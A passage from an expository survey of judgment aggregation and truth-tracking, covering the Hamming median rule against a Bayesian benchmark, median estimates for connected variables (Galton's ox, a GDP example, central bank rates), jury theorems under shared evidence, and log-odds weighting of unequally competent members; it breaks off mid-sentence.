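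Being a maximum-likelihood estimate under some error model is only weak support for a rule. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, found that only some voting rules have this property if voters make their errors independently, but every rule does if their errors can be related in any way. Pivato argues that one should first describe how the voters go wrong and then work out the best rule, rather than start with a familiar rule and invent a scenario to justify it.

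### Simulations of merging

Pigozzi and Hartmann's *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking* tests the Hamming median rule under the standard model. It compares the rule with premise-based and conclusion-based voting in groups of 3 to 51, with the prior probability q of each premise set at 0.5 or 0.2. The paper is an unfinished draft and presents its results only in graphs.

For the whole judgment set, they found that merging performed best with three voters, while the premise-based procedure was slightly better with 11 and 21 voters at high competence. For the conclusion alone, merging performed much better than the other two procedures in small groups. In larger groups it was best only at middling competence, and usually fell between the other two at other competence levels. They suggested that merging "works best for realistic cases", meaning competence near 0.5.

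Merging's advantage with three voters comes from their formula, which counts merging as successful whenever the correct set is among the closest, even if other sets are equally close. With three voters, merging differs from the premise-based procedure only when the judgments follow the pattern in the three-judge table, where three sets tie. At competence 0.6 and even priors, the formula gives merging a probability of 0.461 of getting the whole set right, compared with 0.420 for the premise-based procedure. Choosing one of the tied sets at random lowers merging's probability to 0.413.

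Merging's success rate on the conclusion also depends on how ties are treated. It is 0.765 if all ties count as successes and 0.726 if ties are broken at random, compared with 0.734 for the conclusion-based procedure. If ties always count against R, the two procedures are identical for three voters.

The draft also reports that, with q = 0.2 and competence around 0.5, merging reaches the right conclusion with probability "almost 1". This accuracy comes from the low prior: when each premise is true with probability 0.2, the conclusion R is false with probability 0.96. At competence 0.5 the votes carry no information, and a large group that uses the Hamming median rule almost never accepts R, so it is right about 96 per cent of the time, as a group that always rejected R would be.

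### Weights against a Bayesian benchmark

Hartmann and colleagues made a more careful comparison, counting a tie as a rejection of R. As a benchmark, they added an outsider who knows the members' competence p and the prior q, uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of R from the votes, and accepts R if this exceeds one half. Under the model's assumptions, no rule can be right about R more often.

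The earlier version plots results for competence of 0.56, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.8 and for q of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With q = 0.3, the premise-based procedure was worse than both rivals at the two lower levels of competence, especially in small groups. With q = 0.5, it was again worse than both at 0.56, especially in small groups, but clearly better at 0.64. With q = 0.7, it was clearly the best at any competence below 0.8. At 0.8 and above, the choice of rule hardly mattered.

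The table gives the probability of a correct answer on R for eleven members with competence 0.6, in the same model.

| Rule | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based (t = 0) | 0.853 | 0.784 | 0.705 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.657 |
| Hamming median (t = 1) | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.615 |
| Conclusion-based | 0.911 | 0.776 | 0.579 |
| Bayesian benchmark | 0.914 | 0.798 | 0.722 |
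| Always reject R | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.510 |

With even priors, the Hamming median rule does slightly better than both of the usual procedures. A weight of 0.5 does better still and comes within 0.004 of the benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues had suggested this weight for small groups whose competence is in doubt, such as a lay jury in a criminal trial.

The q = 0.3 column is weak evidence for a heavy weight on R, even though it looks like the most favorable case. Always rejecting R does slightly better there than the Hamming median rule, and even the benchmark gains almost nothing from the votes. At q = 0.7, where the votes matter most, the premise-based procedure comes within 0.02 of the benchmark and the others do much worse.

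Large groups have less reason to put weight on the conclusion. If both premises are true, a share p of a very large group accepts each premise and a share p² accepts R. The rule then accepts R only if (2p − 1) + t(2p² − 1) is above zero. This requires p to be above about 0.58 for t = 0.5 and about 0.618 for the Hamming median rule (t = 1), compared with 0.5 for the premise-based procedure and 0.707 for the conclusion-based procedure. If p is below a rule's threshold, the rule almost always rejects R in a large group, so its reliability approaches 1 − q², the probability that R is false.

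Hartmann and colleagues state these thresholds for any number of premises, but the formula is correct only for two. With k premises, the Hamming median rule requires a competence p for which p + p^k exceeds 1, so p must be above about 0.68 for three premises, 0.75 for five and 0.84 for ten. Long conjunctions therefore create a problem for this rule as well as for the conclusion-based procedure, though a less severe one.

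They also tested whether penalising wrong acceptances would change the result. In a group of eleven with p = q = 0.7, they gave each correct decision a value of 1, each wrong refusal a value of 0, and each wrong acceptance a penalty of either 0.5 or 1. The expected value still fell as the weight on R increased. In a further test, with correlated premises and seven members, a weight near 1 did best at competence 0.6 and a low weight did best at 2/3. This test is hard to interpret because its probabilities allow R to be true while a premise is false, which the legal rule forbids.

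### If the outsider misjudges the members

The benchmark's accuracy depends on how well the outsider estimates the members' competence. Hartmann and colleagues varied this estimate for groups of eleven with q = 0.5 and true competence of 0.55 or 2/3. An outsider who greatly overestimates the members treats even a narrow majority on a premise as decisive, and so follows the premise-based procedure. Underestimating the members could give much worse results. They concluded that overestimating an advisory board is safer than underestimating it, and suggested that this might explain why people often treat expert panels' reports on climate change "like revealed truths".

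That advice is too general. An outsider who thinks the members are no better than coin tosses ignores their votes and always rejects R, which is right with probability 0.75. If the members' true competence is 2/3, the outsider would do much better with the premise-based procedure, which is right with probability 0.885. But if their competence is 0.55, that procedure is right with probability only 0.700, so ignoring the members is better than trusting them too much. The worst results come from estimates well below one half, which lead the outsider to treat a vote for a premise as evidence against it.

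With the coin-tosser estimate, the outsider rejects R even if all the members accept P, Q and R. Hartmann and colleagues call this absurd in the earlier version, since such agreement suggests that the estimate was wrong. But using the same votes both to revise the estimate and to judge R would count the data twice. Averaging over a range of possible competences reduces the problem but, in their view, doesn't remove it. They recommend the Bayesian method mainly where someone can measure reliability independently, for example when combining readings from several scientific instruments.

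### Nehring and Pivato's majoritarian case

The best-developed argument for the Hamming median rule doesn't rely on an error model. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, start from the principle that a group should follow its majorities as far as consistency allows, and override smaller majorities before larger ones. This principle, which they call supermajority efficiency, rules out a judgment set if, for every size, some other set agrees with at least as many majorities of that size or larger, and for some size agrees with more.

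In the harbour example, the majorities are five to two for each premise and four to three against the conclusion. Approving the harbour matches both larger majorities. Accepting only one premise matches one larger majority and the smaller one, so the principle rules it out. In the three-judge table, every majority is two to one, and the principle rules out only the set that rejects everything.

Nehring and Pivato use three axioms to settle the remaining cases. The first extends supermajority efficiency to several problems of the same kind taken together. The second, reinforcement, requires that if two separate groups choose the same judgment set, they also choose it when they vote together. The third, continuity, requires the result to be robust to small changes in the distribution of opinions. Under some technical conditions on the agenda, the Hamming median rule is the only rule that satisfies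 all three.

Without reinforcement, the other axioms allow a family of "additive majority rules", which may, for instance, give near-unanimous majorities disproportionate weight. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, describe the output of such a rule as the consensus that is "on balance most plausible".

Although they distinguish a consensus, which an impartial observer could infer from the members' views, from a mere compromise, their axioms measure plausibility by the size of majorities and assume nothing about how often members are right. The rule they support therefore ignores the judges' competence, which determines whether R is probably true on the three-judge table. It also treats a majority against R as separate from the votes on P and Q, although it is not separate in the standard model. The closest link to accuracy is reinforcement. *Designing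 Rules to Pick a Rule* points out that no rule that violates reinforcement can be a maximum-likelihood estimate for independent voters.

In slides called *Majority Rule*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) note that the symmetry of an agenda can sometimes justify weighting every question equally, as it does for rankings. In their later paper, they say that equal weights for premises and conclusions would seem "quite arbitrary". They extend the theorem to unequal weights, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be, so a court would need another way to choose them.

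### Belief merging and other distances

The Hamming median rule came to judgment aggregation from belief merging, a field of computer science that combines conflicting databases, sensor readings or expert opinions into a consistent result. The legal rule linking P, Q and R serves as an "integrity constraint", a condition the merged result must satisfy. Unlike judges, the sources need not answer every question or even satisfy the constraint themselves.

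Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis studied how belief merging relates to judgment aggregation by comparing two ways to reach a group's judgments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. One merges everything the members believe and then reads off the answers to the agenda. The other reads off each member's answers and then aggregates them. In general, merging first can contradict the result of aggregators that preserve majorities or unanimity. The two methods agree for some aggregators if the agenda lists every possible state of the world. Their agreement doesn't show that either reaches the truth, which depends crucially on the choice of distance.

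The "drastic" distance is 0 between identical judgment sets and 1 between any others. Minimising the total distance to the members' judgment sets therefore selects the set with the most supporters. This is the situation-based procedure without its tie-break, so large competent groups almost always find the correct set.

The Endpoint rule takes the majority answer on every question and then chooses the consistent set of answers nearest to those majorities. It ignores how large the majorities are, so it produces a three-way tie in the harbour example, where the Hamming median rule has a clear winner. When P and Q are true and competence is between 0.5 and 0.707, the discursive dilemma persists in large groups, so adding members does not break Endpoint's tie.

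The minimax rule fails more completely. It minimises the distance to the most dissatisfied member, which may be fair. But in a large group of fallible members, somebody will submit each of the four consistent sets. Accepting everything and rejecting everything are then each at distance 3 from some member, while accepting just one premise is at most 2 from anyone. Minimax therefore produces a tie between "P only" and "Q only", whatever the facts are and however competent the members.

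## The issue-by-issue median and numerical estimates

Many expert panels estimate quantities instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List ask how such panels can be consistent and accurate when the quantities are connected. Their main candidate is the issue-by-issue median, which takes the middle estimate of each quantity separately.

### Galton's ox

Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907) reports the ox-weighing competition mentioned earlier, in which the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what the ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton threw out 13 defective or illegible cards, which left 787. He treated the middle guess as the voice of the people because a majority of the visitors would call any other figure too high or too low.

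Both numbers are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, so the median was off by 11 pounds, or nearly 1 per cent. It was still much closer than most individual guesses, since half of the visitors were off by at least 35 pounds. The mean of all the guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly the weight of the ox.

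Only one visitor guessed the true weight. Another 352 guessed too low and 434 guessed too high, so the median was too high. The mean was right because the low guesses were further off on average, which made up for their smaller number.

The result for one ox doesn't establish that the mean is the better rule, and Dietrich and List give several reasons for preferring the median. A few guesses of a million pounds would greatly raise the mean but leave the median almost unchanged. The median also requires only that answers can be ranked from low to high, so it works for exam grades or for answers such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The mean requires a scale on which differences have a fixed meaning. If experts can report an earthquake's severity on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, the mean depends on which one they use.

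### Three experts and one product

Problems arise when a panel estimates several connected quantities. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP. They agree that GDP is productivity multiplied by employment, and each expert's figures fit this equation.

| | Productivity (euros) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
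| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The discursive dilemma also arises with numerical estimates. The median productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The means are inconsistent too, because mean productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, which differs from the mean GDP.

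When the constraint involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, the means of the members' estimates always satisfy it if each member's own estimates do, but the medians may not. *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (Claussen and Røisland 2010) gives the example of a central bank board with nine members. With inflation on target at 2 per cent, the board's agreed rule sets the interest rate at 2 plus the "neutral" real rate plus half the output gap (how far the economy is running above its normal level). Three members put the neutral rate at 2 and the gap at 1, three put them at 2.5 and 0, and three at 2 and 0. The rule therefore gives a rate of 4.5 per cent for the first six members and 4 per cent for the other three. The median of these rates is 4.5, but the median neutral rate is 2 and the median gap is 0, which together imply a rate of 4.

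### The impossibility theorem for connected variables

Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid such conflicts while meeting six conditions. Three are familiar from List and Pettit's theorem: the rule must accept every profile of consistent estimates (universality), always return consistent estimates (collective rationality) and treat all members equally (anonymity). The others are:

- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group is split between two complete sets of estimates and one camp wins. If the camps swapped sets, the same camp would still win.
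- Issuewise independence: the group's figure for each variable depends only on the members' figures for that variable.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's own set of estimates, the result doesn't change.

The theorem applies whenever there is a set of three or more answers that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection of them could be. The experts' three medians are such a set, because any two are compatible but all three are not. Leaving ties aside, each of the familiar rules breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions.

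| Rule | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue median | Collective rationality |
| Issue-by-issue mean | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Most popular complete set of estimates | Issuewise independence |
| Hamming median and other distance-based rules | Issuewise independence |
| One member decides | Anonymity |

The mean violates reinforcement monotonicity because it changes whenever a single member's estimate does. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when one member moves from 10 to 15.

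If the constraint is a simple sum, such as a total cost made up of several parts, the mean is always consistent and meets all five conditions other than reinforcement monotonicity. The theorem then doesn't rule out the mean for a panel willing to give up that condition. Dietrich and List accept that reinforcement monotonicity and issuewise independence are the conditions most open to dispute, and defend them mainly because any rule that members can't manipulate must satisfy both. For accuracy alone, issuewise independence looks like a poor requirement. If the experts worked out GDP from productivity and employment, their estimates of those two variables are evidence about GDP, but a panel that follows the condition can't use them to estimate it.

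### Competence for estimates

To extend Condorcet's theorem, Dietrich and List need a version of competence that suits quantities. Hardly anyone guesses an ox's weight to the pound, so they can't require members to be right more often than not. They call a member competent on a variable if, whatever the facts are,

- the probability of not overestimating it is above one half, and
- the probability of not underestimating it is above one half.

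On a yes-or-no question, this is Condorcet's condition. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, nobody can overestimate a true "yes", so the condition only requires the member to say "yes" with probability above one half.

If members are competent on every variable, equally reliable and independent given the facts, then for each variable the probability that the median is exactly right never falls as the group grows, and it tends to 1. The theorem follows from applying Condorcet's result twice. With an odd number of members, the median is too high only if more than half of the members are too high. Each member is too high with probability below one half, so the chance of this shrinks towards zero. The same argument applies to a median that is too low.

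The median of a large group's estimates can be almost certain to be exactly right even when each member's estimate is probably wrong. Suppose that each estimate is too low with probability 0.45, too high with probability 0.45 and exactly right with probability 0.1. The median is then exactly right with probability 0.15 for three members, 0.27 for eleven, 0.69 for 101 and above 0.99 for 1,001.

Inconsistency then disappears as well. If each of the three economic medians is right with probability 0.99, all three are right with probability at least 0.97. When all three are right, they satisfy the agreed product because the true values do.

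The definition requires members to have some chance of hitting the true value exactly, because its two probabilities add up to 1 plus the probability of being exactly right and otherwise could not both exceed one half. At Plymouth, one visitor in 787 guessed the exact weight. At that rate, even if the other guesses had been evenly split between too high and too low, it would have taken more than two million visitors to give the median a 95 per cent chance of being right to the pound.

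The guesses were also unbalanced. If visitors had been equally likely to guess too high and too low, a split as uneven as 434 to 352 would occur less than once in 200 competitions. A larger crowd of similar visitors would probably have settled on a figure slightly above the true weight. They would have done better if asked only to place the ox in the right 50-pound band. According to Galton's table, about 30 per cent of the guesses were below 1,175 pounds and about 35 per cent were above 1,225, so the visitors were competent at that task, though not at naming its weight to the pound.

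It is also hard for judges to be competent on every variable if they deduce some judgments from others. Judges who are competent on both premises of the contract case may still usually get the conclusion wrong when it is true, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The same can happen with products. Suppose that each expert is exactly right about productivity with probability 0.45, too high with probability 0.45 and too low with probability 0.1, and that the same probabilities hold independently for employment. The experts are competent on both variables, but each has a probability of about 0.61 of overestimating GDP, because this happens whenever one estimate is too high and the other is not too low. In a large panel, the medians for productivity and employment will be right and the median for GDP will be too high.

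### Grades

The closest earlier result to this theorem concerns a single variable. In *Democracy without Enlightenment*, Morreau (2020) proved a jury theorem for taking the median grade in groups that grade things, such as committees that rank risks or fund research. Morreau argues that median grading can find the truth where majority voting would lead a poorly informed assembly to the wrong answer.

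For example, suppose two research proposals deserve grades of 3 and 2 out of 5, and each reviewer is equally likely to be one of three types.

| | Proposal A (deserves 3) | Proposal B (deserves 2) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Type 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Type 3 | 4 | 1 | A |

Two in three reviewers prefer the worse proposal, so a large panel that votes between the two will almost certainly choose it. But for each proposal, a third of the reviewers give a grade that is too low, a third give the right grade and a third give one that is too high. The median grades of a large panel will therefore almost certainly be 3 and 2, which rank the proposals correctly.

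Individual members need not be competent. In a 2018 talk at ILLC's *Computational Social Choice Seminar*, Morreau said the requirement concerns how errors are distributed across the whole group. Dietrich and List also note that average competence is enough for the median to become infallible as the group grows without limit. Suppose that half the members are optimists who overestimate with probability 0.85 and underestimate with probability 0.05, and the other half are pessimists with the probabilities reversed. On average, a member is too high with probability 0.45 and too low with probability 0.45, so the median of a large balanced group will be right, while the median of a large group made up only of optimists will be too high.

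People may also mean different things by the same grade. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, simulated expert panels that had to pick the most probable of several events using labels such as "good chance" and "unlikely". The panels did much better than their individual members, and precise probabilities would have improved their choices only slightly. Agreeing on what the labels meant could make a panel considerably worse. One likely reason is that if everyone uses "good chance" for anything above 80 per cent, well-informed members will give the same grade to events with probabilities of 85 and 95 per cent. If members draw the line in different places, some of them will grade the two events differently.

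### Shared evidence

Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their first truth-tracking theorem very unrealistic. The main difficulty is that members share evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argued that no single idea of probability justifies both independence and competence. Independence is plausible within a single case with its particular evidence, but competence is plausible only across many cases. In a single case, an innocent defendant may have confessed to protect someone else, and an observer can't rule this out without already knowing who is guilty.

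*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) describes a hypothetical government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and does not let them confer. Their errors would still be related, because they use the same theories and read the same bank accounts, which make the banks look healthier than they are. Even weather that gave them all headaches would make their errors related.

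They fix this by treating all such common influences, even the weather, as part of the problem the group faces. This makes independence plausible again, but competence then varies from problem to problem.

Average competence above one half is no longer enough to make a large group reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who face easy and difficult problems equally often, and are right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is right with probability 0.74. A large group is right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every difficult one, so reliability falls towards 0.5 as the group grows. It falls slowly, to about 0.71 with 101 voters and 0.51 with 10,001.

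Their theorem therefore requires what they call a tendency to competence, the condition mentioned earlier. For every ε, a competence of ½ + ε must be at least as probable as one of ½ − ε. The example violates this condition because a competence of 0.49 has probability ½ and one of 0.51 has probability 0.

The condition works because a majority's reliability is symmetrical around competence 0.5. For example, adding two voters raises it at competence 0.6 by exactly as much as it lowers it at competence 0.4. If problems with competence 0.6 are at least as common as problems with competence 0.4, the gains at least offset the losses. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this effect.

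| Competence on the problem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a problem | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A single voter is right with probability 0.57. The probability rises to 0.587 for three voters, 0.612 for eleven and 0.647 for 101, but it can never exceed 0.65, the share of problems on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Adding voters beyond the first hundred therefore barely helps. Making misleading problems rarer helps much more, which is why Dietrich and Spiekermann think their theorem restores the importance of education and discussion, since in Condorcet's version a large enough crowd is almost infallible without either.

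Dietrich and List carry this over to the median. Members tend to be competent on a variable if their probability of not overestimating it meets the condition above, and so does their probability of not underestimating it. The probability that the median is exactly right is

P(median not too high) + P(median not too low) − 1.

The argument about gains and losses applies to each of the first two terms, so larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. But as the group grows, the probability that its median is right approaches a limit below 1 unless members are competent in every situation. If shared evidence leads most members to estimate too high in one case out of ten and too low in another, the median of even a very large group will be right in at most eight of the ten.

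The medians also need not become consistent, since nothing guarantees that they all approach the truth. This makes the earlier theorem much less reassuring, because members of real panels nearly always share evidence. A larger panel is still no worse than a smaller one on variables where members tend to be competent, but this is a more modest claim.

Some kinds of influence between voters are less harmful than others. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still converges to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how far their errors go together) becomes small as the population grows. The average shrinks if each voter talks only to a few friends, because most pairs of voters in a large society then have little effect on each other. It does not shrink if everyone reads the same misleading report.

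### Estimates with a known bias

When members tend to err in one direction, the group can correct for it by using an estimate other than the median. *A skewed jury theorem* (Kilinc 2025) replaces the median with other quantiles, such as the estimate a quarter of the way up the ordered list. According to Dietrich and List, a member's probability of not overestimating and probability of not underestimating then no longer both have to exceed one half. They only have to add up to more than 1, which means that members have some chance of being exactly right.

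The group must then choose a position between the share of members whose estimates are too low and the share whose estimates are either too low or exactly right. If 20 per cent are too low, 10 per cent are exactly right and 70 per cent are too high, any position between 20 and 30 per cent up the list will give the right answer in a large group. Most members would reject that answer as too low, and Kilinc accepts that the method sometimes favours minority opinions over the majority's.

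It is hard to find out how large the bias is. In Galton's published table, the estimate 45 per cent of the way up is 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight, but nobody could have known to pick that position before the ox was weighed. General knowledge about human error might have made the estimate worse. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) describes a human tendency to underestimate large quantities. An organiser who corrected for this by using the estimate 55 per cent of the way up would have announced 1,214 pounds and increased the error. The method suits panels, such as weather forecasters, that answer many similar questions and later learn the results.

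### Profiles on which the medians agree

Dietrich and List suggest two ways to keep some of the median's advantages and avoid inconsistency. One is to use it only on "comonotone" profiles, in which, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The members can then be ordered from lowest to highest estimates, and the group adopts the estimates of the person in the middle, as in the similar case for majority voting.

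The three economic experts are not like this, because expert 2 has the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment. If experts 1, 2 and 3 had instead submitted productivity figures of 100,000, 106,000 and 116,000 euros and employment figures of 25, 26 and 39 million workers, both medians would have been expert 2's figures, giving a GDP of 2,756 billion euros.

If errors on productivity and employment are independent and there are no ties, three experts fall into the same order on both variables with probability 1/6, and five experts with probability 1/120. Such comonotone profiles are more likely when a member's general optimism or pessimism affects all of their estimates. Comonotonicity makes the result consistent, but not more likely to be correct.

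### Medians on the premises only

The more practical proposal is a premise-based procedure for numbers. The panel picks some variables as premises, takes the median estimate of each, and calculates the other variables from those medians. With productivity and employment as the premises, the three experts' GDP forecast is 2,756 billion euros.

Calculating GDP from the premise medians can be far more accurate than taking the median of the experts' GDP estimates. Suppose each of 101 experts is exactly right about each premise with probability 0.45 and too high with probability 0.45. Both premise medians are then right with probability 0.71, and so is the GDP figure calculated from them. The median of the GDP estimates is too high with probability at least 0.98.

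Claussen and Røisland compared the two methods for a central bank responding to an unexpected rise in inflation. The best response depends on how strongly economic activity affects inflation. If the effect is weak, slowing the economy achieves little, and if it is strong, a small slowdown is enough, so the best response is largest when the effect is moderate. In their model, with uncertainty ignored and their figures used for the other quantities, members who put the effect at 0.05, 0.125 and 0.35 would favour interest-rate responses of 2.1, 3.4 and 2.4 times the shock. The median response is 2.4, but the response that fits the median estimate is 3.4, so the two methods can conflict even with a single premise.

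One simulation of a committee that sets interest rates drew the members' estimates 100,000 times, with independent and unbiased errors around the true values, and measured the resulting damage from unstable inflation and output. When members disagreed about the effect of activity on inflation, voting on that premise gave better results than voting directly on the interest rate, however confident members were in their own estimates. When they disagreed only about the size of two economic shocks, which enter the interest rate formula as a weighted sum, the two methods did equally well on average, although they gave different interest rates in more than two thirds of the meetings.

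Voting directly on the interest rate did better in one case, when members disagreed about how strongly interest rates affect demand and were overconfident in their estimates. Overconfident members prefer too strong a response, but taking the median of their preferred rates tends to produce a weaker response than their median estimate implies, so the two errors partly cancel out. Mistakes can similarly lead the conclusion-based procedure to correctly reject unworthy candidates. These results come from one economic model, and Claussen and Røisland don't think any general theorem favours either method.

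A drawback of the premise-based method is that its result depends on which variables the panel treats as premises, so the same three experts can produce three different forecasts.

| Variables used as premises | Productivity (euros) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Productivity and GDP | 106,000 | 27.4 million | 2,900 billion |
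| Employment and GDP | 111,500 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

All three forecasts are consistent, and they differ by about 5 per cent on each variable that changes. Someone who wants a higher GDP figure could get it by choosing the premises, without altering any estimates.

Dietrich and List recommend the method mainly where some variables clearly depend on others. For accuracy, it matters more which variables the members have their own evidence about. If the experts estimate productivity and employment by studying firms and labour markets, then multiply the two to get GDP, productivity and employment should be the premises. If they estimate GDP from tax receipts and work backwards to employment, GDP should be a premise. There may be no good choice of premises for the climate or a whole economy, where every variable affects the others and different experts start from different ones.

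## Unequal competence and missing answers

Experts on a panel usually know different things, but most of the results so far treat members as equally competent. For instance, Hartmann and Sprenger's proof that the premise-based procedure is the best unbiased rule requires that no member be better than another at judging the same premise.

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question. The first has competence 0.9 and says yes, and the other two have competence 0.6 and say no. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. With even priors, yes is therefore four times as likely as no, so the first person is right with probability 0.8, but a majority-preserving rule has to answer no.

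Averaged over all possible votes, a simple majority of this group is right with probability 0.792. The group would do better to rely on the first member alone, who is right with probability 0.9.

### Weighting votes by log-odds

With independent errors, each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by the voter's own odds of being right, p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each member's vote gets the weight

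w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and with even priors the group should choose the answer with the greater total weight. The weight is 0 at competence 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7 and 2.20 at 0.9, so it takes six members at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and a vote for yes counts as evidence for no. If the priors are uneven, the group adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the yes side and leaves the members' weights alone.

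No rule can be right more often than the log-odds rule. However the votes split, any rule has to back one side, and the log-odds rule always backs the side more likely to be right. Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) contains an early version of this result for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as a firm's department heads. Shapley and Grofman proved it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then learned that engineers working on pattern recognition and automata already knew the mathematics.

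Shapley and Grofman's main example has two members who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6. A simple majority of all five is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than following one of the stronger members alone. The log-odds rule reaches 0.927. It follows the two stronger members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, so even the weaker members improve the group's accuracy.

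A member's weight depends only on that member's competence, but the member's influence also depends on the competence of the others. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the third member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule is a simple majority, although the third member's weight hasn't changed.

### Different experts on different premises

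When the group judges several premises, each member needs a separate weight for each premise. The group takes a weighted vote on every premise and deduces the conclusion from the results. This gives the most probable judgment set if the premises are independent with even priors and members' errors on different premises are unrelated.

The weights can change how we should interpret the three-judge table, where judge 1 accepts P and Q, judge 2 accepts only P and judge 3 accepts only Q. Suppose judge 1 has competence 0.6 on both premises, and judges 2 and 3 each have competence 0.9 on one premise and 0.6 on the other.

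| Who is the expert | Probability of P | Probability of Q | Probability of R | Most likely judgment set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 2 on P, judge 3 on Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes to all three |
| Judge 3 on P, judge 2 on Q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | No to all three |

Each expert accepts the premise they know about in the first case and rejects it in the second. The votes are identical, so an aggregator that ignores who is expert on what must return the same verdict in both cases.

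### Dividing the premises among subgroups

A simpler way to use expertise is the procedure List calls distributed premise-based. The group splits into subgroups, one for each premise. Each subgroup judges its premise by majority vote, and the group deduces the conclusion from the results. For example, the members of a tenure committee who know about teaching could judge the candidate's teaching, and the rest could judge the research.

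Splitting a group so that each subgroup judges one premise leaves fewer people voting on each, so it improves accuracy only if members judge better when they have one premise to think about. In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives the example of twenty people with competence 0.6 on each of two premises. If ties count as failures, their majority is right about any one premise with probability 0.755, and about both with probability 0.57. If two subgroups of ten specialise and their competence rises to 0.7, each subgroup is right with probability 0.850, and both are right with probability 0.72. If specialising didn't improve competence, the probability of getting both premises right would fall to 0.40.

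List calculated how competent specialists must be for the split to break even.

| Competence without specialising | Two premises, 50 people | Three premises, 51 people | Four premises, 52 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.539 |
| 0.6 | 0.639 | 0.668 | 0.692 |
| 0.75 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.910 |

List calls the required improvement strikingly small. That description suits people who are barely better than a coin toss, but it suits the bottom row less well, where members dividing up four premises must cut their error rate from one in four to about one in eleven. As a rough guide for large groups of weak judges, the margin by which competence exceeds one half must be multiplied by the square root of the number of premises.

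The result also depends on which judge rules on which premise. In the three-judge table, the defendant is not liable if judge 1 rules on P and judge 2 on Q, but liable if judge 2 rules on P and judge 3 on Q.

If members already differ in expertise and wouldn't judge a premise any better by focusing on it alone, dividing the premises among subgroups only discards votes. Assigning a premise to one subgroup gives everyone else's vote on it a weight of zero. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the two experts alone would be right with probability 0.9 if they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, compared with 0.927 with the others' help.

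### When people answer only some of the questions

In practice, some members may answer one question while others answer several. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study groups in which each person judges one or both of two premises. A person who judges only one is right with probability s, while a person who judges both is right about each with a lower probability b, because of time pressure or divided attention. Both probabilities are above one half, and everyone reports what they think.

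In Terzopoulou and Endriss's example, a hiring committee will appoint Alice if and only if two of her papers are excellent. Professor 1 has read only the first paper and thinks it is excellent. Professors 2 and 3 have read both and think only the second is excellent. Terzopoulou and Endriss recommend taking a weighted majority on each premise, with weight ln(s/(1 − s)) for people who judged one premise and ln(b/(1 − b)) for people who judged both, and then deducing the conclusion. If b is 0.6, professor 1 outweighs the other two on the first paper when s is above about 0.69, and the committee appoints Alice.

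They state that no rule is more accurate on the conclusion. Their argument is that, with even priors, the probability of a correct conclusion is

1/2 + (probability of being right about P) × (probability of being right about Q)/2,

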